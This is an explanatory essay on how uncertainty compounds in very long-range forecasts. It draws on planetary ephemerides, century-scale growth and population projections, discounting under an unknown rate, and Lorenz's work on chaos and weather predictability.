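# How small uncertainties grow in very long-range forecasts, and what long-run planning can still rely on

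## What a very long-range forecast says and how its uncertainty is measured

Very long-range forecasting means estimating what the world will be like a century or more from now, and sometimes thousands of years from now. Astronomers do it for the planets and demographers for population. Economists need it to put a price on carbon dioxide, because the gas stays in the air so long that its damage depends on how many people there will be in 2200 or 2300 and how rich they are. Nuclear waste regulators look ten thousand years ahead or more.

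Some long-range forecasts are very accurate. Astronomers predict where the planets will be with an ephemeris, a computed timetable of positions that they fit to past observations and then run forward. *La2010* (Laskar, Fienga and colleagues, 2011) reported on two ephemerides, one from Paris and one from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California. Their positions for the inner planets, including Venus, differed by only a few kilometres after 100 years. Venus moves at about 35 kilometres a second, so it covers that distance in roughly a tenth of a second. *INPOP new release* (Fienga, Manche and colleagues, 2014) found that a later Paris ephemeris and JPL's never differed by more than 17 metres on the distance from Earth to Venus between 1980 and 2020. Two models that rest on much the same observations can share a mistake, but *Uncertainties in the JPL Planetary Ephemeris* (Folkner) estimated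 the error directly and put it under a kilometre for Venus in every year from 1950 to 2050.

Forecasts of income a century ahead are very uncertain. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) fits a statistical model to up to 118 years of data on GDP per person (what a country produces in a year, divided by its population) for 113 countries and projects growth over the next 100 years. Its middle estimate for the world is 2.0% a year, which would multiply income about sevenfold. It gives a two-in-three chance that growth will be between 1.1% and 3.0% a year, which would make income three to nineteen times what it is today. *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) reports nearly the same result from a survey of economists, with a median of 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100 and a standard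 deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1.1 percentage points.

Astronomers can predict where Venus will be in 2100 to within a few kilometres, while economists cannot predict average income a century ahead to within a factor of six. Subject matter alone does not determine how well something can be forecast. Weather obeys physics as strictly as Venus does, yet nobody can forecast the rain on a particular day next year, because weather is chaotic. And some facts about people can be forecast fairly safely far ahead. For example, everyone who will be 80 in 2100 has already been born.

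### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

The *horizon* is how far ahead a forecast or plan looks. The US Social Security Administration looks up to 75 years ahead (Lunsford and West, 2023, *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*). *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) projects population, income and emissions to 2300. JPL's latest two ephemerides, which give the positions of bodies in the solar system over time, reach further. According to AAS Nova's *Selections from 2021* (2021), one is best for dates up to 2650 and the other for dates up to the year 17191.

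A *forecast* is a statement of how likely different outcomes are. Long-range forecasters often give it as a *prediction interval*, which is a range and the probability that the outcome will fall inside it. For example, Müller and colleagues give a two-in-three chance of growth between 1.1% and 3.0% a year over the coming century.

A *projection* is a weaker claim. It describes what follows if certain stated assumptions hold, without claiming that they will. In *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (2026), economists ran one model of the world economy on United Nations population figures from 2017 and again on those from 2024. Switching to the 2024 figures, which have far fewer births in China, lowers China's projected share of world output in 2100 from 25.6% to 14.9%. Marginal Revolution's *Some fertility and AI forecasts* (2026) quotes this result and another,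 that the United States' share would be 9.2% instead of 14.4% if it ended all future immigration. Each figure is the model's output for a given set of assumptions.

A *scenario* is one consistent possible future with no probability attached. *Prosperity within Limits* (Chancel, Mohren and colleagues, 2026) describes a world in which every country reaches 60,000 euros of GDP per person by 2100, and finds that warming could still stay below 2°C, but only under very strict conditions. This analysis doesn't require an estimate of how likely such a world is.

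The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, makes nearly the same distinctions. In the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely", and a scenario "is not a forecast". Under a later IPCC wording, which CPUC's *Reference Sheet of Climate Adaptation Terms* reproduces for California's utilities, a climate forecast also starts from a particular state of the climate and estimates what will actually happen next, while a climate projection simulates the response to an assumed path of emissions. Others use the terms more loosely, and the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) noted that some studies call their best guess a scenario.

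This looseness affects how people use scenarios. When the US government set out to price carbon, its working group took five scenarios that had no probabilities and gave each a one-in-five chance so that it could average them, as Rennert and colleagues recount. The highest of the standard emissions scenarios adds 8.5 watts of heating to every square metre of the Earth. According to *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, its makers gave it no formal probability and chose it to represent the top tenth of the scenarios then in existence. Even so, some modellers treated it as the expected course of a world without climate policy. Estimates of the chance of exceeding it have since fallen from above 10% to below 1%.

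A range of scenarios can look like a prediction interval. In 2004 the UN published scenarios for world population in 2300 that ran from 2.3 to 36.4 billion. Rennert and colleagues' 98% prediction interval for the same year runs from 1.7 to 33.9 billion. The two ranges are similar, but only the second has a stated probability, which readers need to judge how surprising a population outside the range would be.

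### Levels, growth rates and doublings

A level is an amount at a given date, such as income per person in 2100. A growth rate is how fast the level changes, usually in percent per year. Because each year's growth builds on the last, a steady growth rate has a fixed *doubling time* of about 70 years at 1%, 35 years at 2% and 23 years at 3%.

At 2% growth, the level therefore doubles just under three times in a century and ends up a little over seven times where it began. At 1% it doubles about one and a half times and ends up at 2.7 times its starting level, and at 3% it doubles more than four times and ends up at nineteen times.

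Counting doublings means taking a logarithm to base 2, and counting tenfold increases means taking one to base 10. Forecasters use logarithms over long spans because growth and forecasting errors both compound. If the true value turns out to be 30, forecasts of 10 and 90 are equally wrong on a logarithmic scale because each is off by a factor of three, even though the first misses by 20 and the second by 60.

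World population in 2300 shows why the scale helps. Rennert and colleagues give a median of 7.5 billion and a 90% interval from 2.8 to 20.5 billion. The interval looks lopsided in billions because it extends less than 5 billion below the median and 13 billion above it. But its ends are almost exactly the median divided by 2.7 and the median multiplied by 2.7, so the forecast amounts to 7.5 billion, give or take a factor of 2.7.

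Over centuries, growth rates that look only slightly unusual lead to extreme income levels. In the outermost tails of the growth model that Rennert and colleagues used, average income shrinks by 1% a year or grows by 5% a year until 2300. They point out that shrinking by 1% a year would wipe out more than 90% of income per person. Growing by 5% a year would multiply it more than 800,000 times, to over $10 billion. No country in their historical data has sustained annual growth below −1% or above 3% for even a century, so they trimmed those tails.

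Readers of a long-range forecast should check whether an interval is for the growth rate or the level of income, because a longer horizon can narrow the first while widening the second. For the United States, Müller and colleagues give average growth a two-in-three chance of falling between 0.6% and 2.7% a year over the next 50 years, and between 0.7% and 2.6% over the next 100. The range narrows because good and bad decades partly cancel out. But these growth rates imply that income will be between 1.3 and 3.8 times today's level after 50 years, and between 2 and 13 times after 100.

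### How wide an interval should be

An interval can be too narrow or in the wrong place, and its width always depends partly on judgement. For their population forecast, Rennert and colleagues started from the UN's method, which simulates a thousand or more possible paths of births, deaths and migration in every country and takes the interval from their spread. They extended it to 2300 and showed the result to nine demographers, who thought the spread was too small. The simulations put the lower end of the 95% interval for world fertility at 1.66 children per woman. The panel suggested 1.2, so the team added an extra source of random drift to reach that figure. Müller and colleagues faced the same difficulty with income. Their range widened when they assumed that the underlying growth rate changes more from one generation to the next, but their century of data contained very little information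 about how much it changes.

Forecasters aim for *calibration*, a match between the probabilities they state and how often the outcomes occur. If someone gives a hundred 90% intervals, about ninety should contain the true value. Measuring calibration requires forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed old forecasts with horizons of ten years or more and found many that nobody could score. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is not, because it is unclear how reliable they had to be. Most of the forecasts also came without probabilities. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if she claimed 50% confidence and overconfident if she claimed 90%, so we can't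 judge her calibration without knowing what she claimed.

Where people do state probabilities, they are usually too sure of themselves. Granger Morgan, who works on how experts express uncertainty, summarises 21 studies covering more than 10,000 questions. The studies used a "surprise index", the share of true answers that fall outside the range people gave, which would have been 2% if people had been well calibrated. Throughout the studies, people were overconfident and gave ranges that were too narrow. Folkner reports a similar problem in astronomy, where orbits that JPL fitted to separate portions of the data varied about twice as much as the formal uncertainties implied.

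One remedy is to test the experts first, as Rennert and colleagues did before using economists' views on growth to 2300. They asked the economists eleven questions about economics to which they already had the answers, and each economist gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. Six of the nine economists who took the test passed by the usual statistical standard. That is a good result for this kind of test, since three-quarters of the 530 experts in a review of 49 earlier studies failed. The team then gave more weight to the economists who had scored well.

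Another way to test a long-range forecasting method is to apply it to old data and compare its forecasts with what happened. Lunsford and West used long historical records from 23 countries to make forecasts up to 50 years ahead, then checked how often their 68% intervals contained the outcome. For GDP growth, inflation and productivity, the intervals from several of their methods did so about 68% of the time in the median country, though the rate in individual countries could be far from that. Müller and colleagues ran a similar test on their own model. When it was given data only up to 1977, its forecasts of how countries would do relative to the world trend were too high, and about half the countries ended up in the lowest quarter of the forecast range. Forecasts starting from 1987 or 1997 were reasonably good.

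These tests are useful, but they go back only decades. Nobody can yet score a 300-year forecast, and an economist who is well calibrated on questions with known answers may not be well calibrated on questions about the year 2300.

### Where the error comes from

A forecast can be wrong about where things stand now, about how fast they are changing, or about how the system works.

The simplest source of uncertainty is an error in the starting point. In February 2025 astronomers were following an asteroid that had some chance of hitting the Earth seven years later. StatsChat (2025) described their knowledge as a cloud of possible positions that overlapped the place where the Earth would be. As better measurements shrink the cloud, the chance of impact rises while the cloud still covers the Earth, then drops to zero once it no longer does. The starting point for Venus is known very well, because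 astronomers have measured the distance to a spacecraft orbiting it. *The JPL Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE440 and DE441* (Park, Folkner and colleagues, 2021) matches those measurements to about 8 metres.

A forecast that starts from the right position but uses a wrong rate becomes less accurate over time. The error Folkner gives for Mercury grows slowly over the decades because astronomers were slightly unsure of the size of its orbit, which determines how long the planet takes to go around the Sun.

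A wrong model leaves something out or misdescribes it. When Fienga and colleagues compared their ephemeris with laser measurements of the distance to the Moon, the mismatch at one station grew from 5 centimetres in 2006 to 7.6 in 2013. They suspected that the cause was their model of the Moon, which lacked the liquid core included in JPL's.

These errors grow differently over time. A small error in the starting point may stay small for a very long time, as it does for Venus, or even shrink, but in a chaotic system it multiplies until the forecast is useless. An error in the rate adds up steadily for a planet but compounds for anything that grows by a percentage each year. An error in the model follows no general rule. It may go unnoticed while conditions resemble the past and then exceed all the other errors, and an interval computed within the model doesn't account for it.

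## How small errors in growth rates compound

Suppose two forecasters agree about income today but disagree about how fast it will grow. If income starts at L and grows steadily at a rate g, then after T years it is L × e^(gT), where e is about 2.718. Dividing the higher forecast by the lower cancels L and leaves e^(dT), where d is the difference between the two growth rates. The ratio depends only on d and T, so over the same period, forecasts of 1% and 2% growth differ by the same factor as forecasts of 4% and 5%.

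The formula also applies to the error in a single forecast. The forecast's *growth-rate error* is the difference between the assumed rate and the actual average rate over the horizon. If d is this difference, the forecast is off by a factor of e^(dT).

| Difference in growth rate | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points a year | 1.1 | 2.7 | 148 |
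| 0.5 percentage points a year | 1.6 | 148 | 72 billion |
| 1 percentage point a year | 2.7 | 22,000 | 5 × 10²¹ |

Only the product of d and T matters, which is why 148 appears twice. A gap of 0.1 percentage points makes a difference of about 4% over a forty-year career, which few people would notice. Over 5,000 years, the same gap makes a difference of more than a hundredfold. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev reasoned over such spans when he assumed that energy use would grow by 1% a year for thousands of years. When two steady rates lead to levels that differ by a factor of 10²¹, at least one of the rates must have stopped applying long before the end.

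For a forecast to get the level right to within a factor of two, its growth-rate error in percentage points must stay below about 70 divided by the number of years. That allows an error of 0.7 points over a century, 0.07 over a millennium and 0.014 over 5,000 years.

### Yearly shocks and an unknown average rate

Growth varies from year to year, and forecasters are also unsure of its long-run average. Uncertainty about the average matters far more over long horizons.

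Suppose growth each year equals an average rate g plus a random shock, and that the shocks are independent of one another with a standard deviation of σ. Suppose also that the forecaster's uncertainty about g has a standard deviation of s. After T years, the logarithm of income has risen by g × T plus the sum of T shocks. Independent shocks partly cancel, and their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up to σ²T. An error in g pushes the same way every year, so it adds sT to the standard deviation and s²T² to the variance:

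variance of the log level = σ²T + s²T²

If σ is 2 percentage points and s is 0.5, the shocks contribute more of the variance at first, but uncertainty about the average growth rate contributes as much after (2 / 0.5)² = 16 years. After a century it accounts for 0.25 of a total variance of 0.29, and after a thousand years for 25 of 25.4. The standard deviation of the log level is then about 5. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the median, from the median divided by about 20,000 to the median multiplied by about 20,000. With shocks alone, the factor would be 3.5.

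More data would reduce this uncertainty only slowly. If the average rate never changes, n years of data give an estimate of it with a standard error of σ/√n. With this value for s, the error in the average adds more uncertainty than the shocks once T exceeds n, that is, once the forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back. With 118 years of data and the same 2-point shocks, a thousand-year forecast would still have a 95% range from about 1/45 of the central estimate to 45 times it. Estimating the average to within 0.07 points would take some 800 years of records, and the average would have to remain constant throughout.

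Average growth rates change, and this can make very long forecasts less uncertain. Suppose the underlying rate typically differs from a fixed mean by 0.5 percentage points, and any deviation halves in 100 years. A spell of fast growth then lasts a century or two, and over a millennium fast and slow spells partly cancel. The standard deviation of the log level after 1,000 years is 2.6, compared with 5.0 if the rate stays constant, and the 95% range shrinks from 20,000-fold to about 150-fold each way. Once the horizon T is several half-lives long, the variance grows roughly in proportion to T instead of T².

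| 95% range, each way from the median | 100 years | 1,000 years | 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly shocks only | 1.5-fold | 3.5-fold | 16-fold |
| Shocks and a rate that drifts back to its mean | 2.6-fold | 150-fold | 150,000-fold |
| Shocks and an unknown constant rate | 2.9-fold | 20,000-fold | 2 × 10²¹-fold |

After 100 years, a drifting growth rate and an unknown constant one give almost the same range of outcomes, so it is hard to distinguish them with a century of data. After 5,000 years, the ranges differ by a factor of about 10¹⁶.

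The smaller figures for a drifting rate also depend on the forecaster knowing the mean that the rate drifts back to. Uncertainty of just 0.3 points in that mean brings back a term in T² and widens the thousand-year range from 150-fold to about 2,300-fold.

### What a century of growth data can settle

Müller and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this model to get their range of 1.1% to 3.0% a year for world growth over the next century. They extended a method from Müller and Watson's *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction* (2016), which produced intervals for average US growth over 10 to 75 years.

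The model first smooths out fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, which removes ordinary recessions. It then splits each country's income into a world trend and the country's position relative to that trend. For past years, the world trend is essentially the average income of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The trend's growth rate wanders away from a mean and drifts back, as in the example above. The team assumed that these deviations have a half-life of between 50 and 150 years.

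Their middle estimates are 3.3 percentage points for the shocks and 1.1 for the typical deviation of the underlying growth rate, both larger than in the example. With these values, even a rate that drifts back to a known mean with a 100-year half-life gives a log standard deviation of 5.7 after a thousand years. The mean is also poorly known. Their middle estimate is 1.9% a year, with a two-in-three chance that the true value is within about one point of that.

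The variance formula explains why their intervals for average growth narrow between 50 and 100 years while those for income widen. The average growth rate is the total change in log income divided by T, so its standard deviation is that of the log level divided by T. If the spread in log income grows with T, but more slowly, the average rate becomes more certain and the level less certain. Across the 113 countries, the two-in-three interval for average growth is 2.7 points wide at 50 years and 2.2 points wide at 100. But the narrower range compounds for twice as long, so the top of the income interval is about four times the bottom after 50 years and about nine times after 100.

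When the horizon doubles, the interval for world growth barely narrows, from 1.97 points to 1.90. If yearly shocks were the only source of uncertainty, it would have narrowed to about 1.4. Over the next century, world growth in this model therefore behaves almost like a constant whose value is unknown.

The width of the intervals depends heavily on how much the underlying growth rate varies. The team first assumed that its typical deviation lies between 0.1 and 2 points, centred on 1.05. After they fitted the model to 118 years of data, the middle estimate was 1.13 and the range of plausible values had hardly changed. Growth in the OECD countries shows why. It averaged 1.2% a year from 1901 to 1930, then 2.0%, 2.9% and 1.4% in the next three periods of about thirty years. Together, the four periods span roughly one half-life of the process. The differences between them could reflect real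 changes in the underlying rate, but a constant rate of 1.9% also stays inside the model's two-in-three band at every date.

When the team halved the assumed variation, the century-ahead range for world growth narrowed to between 1.45% and 2.87% a year, or a fourfold to seventeenfold rise in income. Raising the variation by half widened the range to between 0.69% and 3.11%, or a twofold to twenty-one-fold rise. The team considers it a strength of the model that it reduces a question about 113 countries over a century to one number that people can argue about. That seems fair, though people will have to base their arguments on something other than these data.

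Pooling the countries also makes extreme forecasts less likely. When the team fitted the model to one country at a time, it extrapolated each country's own past, and the median forecast put South Korea's income per person in a hundred years at more than six times that of the United States. In the pooled model, a country that has moved far from the world trend tends to drift back towards the other countries. The drift is slow, with a middle estimate of 233 years to close half the gap, but it rules out most forecasts like the one for South Korea.

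It also means that uncertainty about relative incomes eventually stops growing. A country's position in the model has a *long-run distribution*, a fixed spread of outcomes that it settles into wherever it starts. The standard deviation of that spread is about a factor of three. The world trend has no such distribution, so uncertainty about it grows without limit. The stable spread is partly the modellers' choice, made because the gaps between countries showed no sign of closing over the past century. With half-lives this long, a century of data can't confirm that countries do return.

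Christensen and colleagues combined a statistical model of slow movements in growth with a survey of economists, who gave low, middle and high estimates for six groups of countries. Their forecast of 2.1% a year, give or take 1.1 percentage points, implies that income in 2100 will be between 2.4 and 17 times its 2010 level, much like the range from Müller and colleagues. This agreement is some support for the range, particularly since it comes partly from people's judgement. But it falls well short of independent confirmation, because the economists knew of the same century of growth that the statistical models drew on. Christensen and colleagues' two methods both gave a wider spread than climate studies were then using. William Nordhaus, one of the team, said in the press release, *Uncertainty in long-run economic growth likely points toward greater emissions* (2018), that "prospects are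 good, but uncertainties are much greater than people realize."

Later work has cast doubt on one of the team's conclusions. When they fed the wider range of growth rates into a climate-economy model, they found a greater than 35% chance that greenhouse gas concentrations would exceed those in the most severe standard scenario. Three years later, Rennert and colleagues asked experts directly about emissions. Many expected the world to abandon fossil fuels faster in richer futures, and emissions in a comparable high scenario were above the 99th percentile of the resulting forecast until the middle of the next century. Uncertainty about growth leads to a wide range of emissions only if the link between growth and emissions holds.

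### Extending the forecast to 2300

Rennert and colleagues worked with Resources for the Future (RFF), a research institute in Washington, and their forecasts are called the RFF projections. For income, they started with 2,000 equally likely paths simulated by the Müller model. They then asked ten economists for the 1st, 5th, 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles of income per person in the OECD in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. They adjusted the probability of each path, but not the path itself, until the whole set matched a blend of the model and the economists' answers. The economists' weight in the blend rises steadily from zero in 2030 to 100% in 2200 and stays there afterwards.

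Most of the economists expected slower growth than in the past hundred years. Their combined range was also narrower than the model's at every date. They most often cited climate change as a reason for low growth, followed by war, natural catastrophes and pandemics. They most often attributed high growth to rapid advances in technology.

Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, project that world income per person will grow at a median rate of 0.88% a year from 2020 to 2300, with a 90% interval from 0.17% to 2.7%. Compounded over those 280 years, income per person would multiply by about 12 at the median rate, 1.6 at the low end and 1,700 at the high end.

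The median itself depends heavily on which forecast one uses. Müller and colleagues' middle estimate for the coming century is 2.0% growth a year. If growth stayed at that rate until 2300, income would multiply about 260-fold instead of twelvefold. The whole difference comes from a gap of 1.1 percentage points in the growth rate, which is one standard deviation in Christensen and colleagues' forecast.

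The interval also leaves some futures out. One economist's answers allowed for events that would end civilisation, and the team excluded those answers because such events were outside the scope of the survey and distorted the combined range. The team also asked the economists to ignore the effects of further climate change, because it planned to calculate that damage separately. Both choices make sense for pricing carbon, but they mean that the 90% interval for how rich people will be in 2300 assumes no civilisation-ending event and no effects from further climate change.

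### Why the mean and the median part

The median is the level that income has an even chance of exceeding. The mean is the average of all possible incomes, weighted by their probabilities. When growth rates are uncertain, the gap between them widens over time, because incomes in the fastest-growing futures become so large that they dominate the average.

Suppose growth is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year, compounded continuously. After 100 years, income has multiplied by either 2.7 or 148. The mean is about 76, nearly all of it from the fast-growth case, and is equivalent to steady growth of 4.3% a year. After 1,000 years, the equivalent steady rate is 4.93%. By then the slow-growth case contributes almost nothing to the mean, although the two cases are still equally likely.

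When uncertainty about the log level is bell-shaped, the mean is larger than the median by a factor of e^(variance / 2). In the example with 2-point shocks and an uncertainty of 0.5 points about the average rate, the mean is 16% above the median after a century and about 330,000 times the median after a millennium. Only about one future in 170 would reach that thousand-year mean. The mean at that horizon is a poor guide to what will probably happen, and it depends almost entirely on the thin upper tail, where the evidence is weakest.

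### Discounting at an unknown rate

Discounting is compound growth in reverse. To compare a future benefit with a cost today, economists calculate how much money would have to be invested now to grow to the value of that benefit. At a *discount rate* of r, a dollar in T years has a present value of e^(−rT) dollars. Over long horizons, present value depends heavily on r. For example, $1,000 a century from now is worth $368 today at 1% and less than $7 at 5%.

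Weitzman (1998) showed in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that when we don't know which rate is right, we should average the present values rather than the rates. With equal odds of 1% and 5%, the average of $368 and $7 is about $187, which is what a single rate of 1.7% would give. The average rate, 3%, would give $50.

As the horizon lengthens, the present value at 5% shrinks towards zero and the present value at 1% makes up nearly all of the average. The effective discount rate therefore falls towards the lowest possible rate. For the mean of a growing quantity, the effective growth rate instead rises towards the highest possible rate.

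| Equal odds of 1% and 5% | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective discount rate for present values | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.07% |
| Effective growth rate of the mean | 3.2% | 4.3% | 4.93% |

If uncertainty about the average discount rate up to year t follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Rennert and colleagues give the effective rate as μ − ½σ²t, provided the payoff doesn't depend on the rate. With a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the effective rate is 2.5% at 100 years and 2.0% at 200. It reaches zero at 600 years and then turns negative, which would mean that a harm counts for more the further away it is. This absurd result arises because a bell curve has no lowest rate at which the effective rate could settle.

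The result also depends on how long high or low rates last. If the rate in this example drifted back to 3% with a half-life of 100 years, the effective rate would be 2.6% after a century, about the same as before. But it would still be 1.8% after a millennium, and it would level off near 1.6%. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) used two centuries of US interest rates to test whether rates drift back to a mean or wander with no tendency to return, but the data could not distinguish between the two models. Growth forecasters have the same difficulty telling these models apart.

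### The objection from future values

The main objection to Weitzman's result is that the same reasoning, applied to future values, leads to the opposite conclusion. The economist Christian Gollier set the two calculations side by side, and the dispute gave the literature the title *Should We Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate?*

If the interest rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, a project that will certainly pay $1,000 in 100 years is worth doing by Weitzman's method if it costs less than $187. If the money went into the bank instead, each dollar would grow to $2.72 at 1% or $148 at 5%, an average of about $76. A deposit of only $13 would therefore produce $1,000 on average, so by this second method the project is worth doing only if it costs less than $13. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 14, even though the odds and the payoff are the same. Under the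 second method, the effective discount rate is 4.3%, and it climbs towards 5% as the horizon lengthens.

A plain average of future dollars treats a dollar as equally valuable in both futures. But a world in which capital earns 5% for a century will usually be much richer than one in which it earns 1%, and an extra dollar does less for richer people. The interest rate measures how much less. In the 5% future, a dollar in year 100 is worth 1/148 of a dollar today, and in the 1% future it is worth 1/2.7. If we weight the gains and losses in each future by those amounts before averaging, the break-even cost is again $187.

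This reply seems right to most economists who treat the problem as one of risk, but it limits when Weitzman's result applies. The result holds only if a dollar today is worth the same whichever rate turns out to be correct, the rate persists, and the payoff is equally large in rich and poor futures. The last condition may not hold for climate policy. The right discount rate is higher if cutting emissions prevents more damage in rich futures, and lower if it prevents more in poor ones. Rennert and colleagues cite respected work on each side.

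Their estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide show how much this can matter. They assumed that climate damage is a percentage of income, so the damage in dollars is largest where people are richest. With a constant discount rate of 2%, the mean damage was $1,557 a tonne. Dropping the richest 1% and the poorest 1% of futures cut it by more than two-thirds, to $450.

They then tied the discount rate to growth, using a rule that goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928:

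r = ρ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, ρ is how much people discount the future only because it is later, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The team set ρ at 0.2% and η at 1.24, which gives a near-term discount rate of about 2%, in line with evidence on interest rates. With these values, the mean damage was $168 a tonne, and dropping the extreme futures changed it by less than a dollar.

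The rule works because two large effects nearly cancel. After 200 years, damage in a future with 4% growth is about 400 times as large in dollars as in one with 1% growth. But the discount rate is also 3.7 points higher, so after discounting, the damage counts for about a quarter as much. The answer no longer depends on the tail of the growth forecast, but it does depend on η, which is partly an ethical judgement about how much a dollar matters to people richer than we are.

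### What governments do

Some governments use lower discount rates for costs and benefits further in the future. *Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, 2014) describes how Britain and France estimated their schedules of rates and discusses whether the United States should do the same. The standard rate in the 2022 Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for appraising public projects, is 3.5% for the first 30 years and falls in steps to 1% after 300 years.

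The United States has mostly used constant discount rates. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's 2003 guidance for assessing regulations, uses 3% and 7% and lets agencies try lower rates when a policy affects later generations. In 2021, the government's interim estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was $51 at a constant 3% rate. Rennert and colleagues note that a 2% rate would have made it about $121. The budget office lowered its standard rate to 2% in November 2023 and allowed declining rates over long horizons, but an executive order in January 2025 directed it to bring back the 2003 version.

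## Chaos and the limits of predicting a single path

Income forecasts are wrong mostly because nobody knows the growth rate. But some systems are unpredictable even when the forecaster knows every rule and rate exactly.

A system is *chaotic* if it meets three conditions. Its rules are fixed, so the same starting point always leads to the same future. Its motion stays within a limited range forever. Paths that start very close together separate exponentially until they are about as far apart as two paths picked at random.

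The meteorologist Edward Lorenz used a simple rule to show how this works. The rule doubles a number between 0 and 1, then subtracts the result from 2 if the original number was above a half. The same rule is then applied to the new number, and so on.

| Step | Starting from 0.370 | Starting from 0.371 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.370 | 0.371 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.960 | 0.968 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.320 | 0.256 | 0.064 |
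| 9 | 0.560 | 0.048 | 0.512 |

The gap between the starting values 0.370 and 0.371 doubles at every step. After nine steps it is about half the whole range, and it can't double again because both numbers have to stay between 0 and 1. From then on, a forecast that starts from 0.371 instead of 0.370 is no better than a guess.

Compound growth is exponential but not chaotic. If two countries both grow at 2% a year and one starts out 1% richer, it will still be 1% richer in a thousand years. An error in the starting level stays the same size in percentage terms, whereas in a chaotic system a starting error is enough by itself to ruin the forecast. The error in a chaotic system also has a maximum size, unlike an error in a growth forecast.

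Chaos differs from randomness in that a chaotic system restarted from exactly the same point would repeat itself exactly. A die can land differently each time, even if every throw is recorded as identical. The difference matters less in practice, because nobody can measure a starting point exactly.

### How far ahead a chaotic system can be forecast

Call the initial error δ₀. While it is small, it grows on average as

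error after time t = δ₀ × e^(λt)

where λ is the rate of separation. The *Lyapunov time* is 1/λ, the time in which the error grows about 2.7-fold. Now let Δ be the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. The forecast is useful until δ₀ × e^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ₀ and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ / δ₀)

Better measurement makes δ₀ smaller, but the forecast horizon grows only with the natural logarithm of the improvement. Measuring ten times more precisely adds 2.3 Lyapunov times to the horizon, a thousand times more precisely adds 6.9, and a million times more precisely adds 13.8.

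Greater precision extends growth forecasts much more than forecasts of chaotic systems. If the growth-rate error is constant, cutting it to a tenth keeps a growth forecast within a factor of two for ten times as long. In Lorenz's number game, where the Lyapunov time is 1.44 steps, knowing the starting number a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by ten steps, whether it previously reached ten steps ahead or a hundred.

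### Lorenz and the weather

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied a layer of fluid warmed from below, in which warm fluid rises and cool fluid sinks. He boiled the motion down to three quantities: the strength of the circulation (X), the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents (Y), and how far the temperature profile from bottom to top departs from a straight line (Z). They obey three equations:

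dX/dt = −10X + 10Y

dY/dt = −XZ + 28X − Y

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

For about 1,650 steps of his computer simulation, the circulation swung back and forth with slowly growing strength. Then it began to reverse direction at irregular intervals. It never settled down, but it stayed within a limited range.

The paper also has a general argument that doesn't depend on these equations. A bounded system must eventually come back very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would nearly repeat its past from then on. So if a system never repeats, even after it has settled into its long-run behaviour, small differences must grow. The weather does not appear to repeat, so Lorenz concluded that precise forecasts of the very distant future were impossible without perfect observations. He could not say how distant that was for the atmosphere, writing that "conceivably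 it could be a few days or a few centuries." According to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*, he never used the word "chaos" in the paper.

Within about a decade, meteorologists had estimated how fast small errors grow. They ran large computer models of the atmosphere twice from slightly different starting points and measured how quickly the runs diverged. *Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) reported that small errors doubled every two to four days. A doubling time of three days means a Lyapunov time of 4.3 days, so by the horizon formula, observations a thousand times more accurate would extend weather forecasts by a month.

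In 1969 Lorenz had already given a reason to think that forecasts can't be extended to a month. The atmosphere has motion at every scale, from gusts to storms thousands of kilometres across, and errors grow faster at smaller scales. An error in a single cloud soon spoils the forecast for the clouds around it, then for the storm they belong to. Suppose errors take five days to spread from ordinary storms to the largest weather patterns, and half as long for each step down in scale. An error at any scale, however small, then reaches the largest patterns within 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 days. Observing successively finer scales extends the forecast by 2.5 days, then 1.25, then about 0.6, but the total never exceeds ten days.

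This limit is stricter than the one ordinary chaos imposes. Under the horizon formula, every thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by seven Lyapunov times, so good enough instruments would allow a forecast of any length. In a system of the kind Lorenz described in 1969, better measurement cannot extend the forecast past a fixed limit. He put that limit at about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

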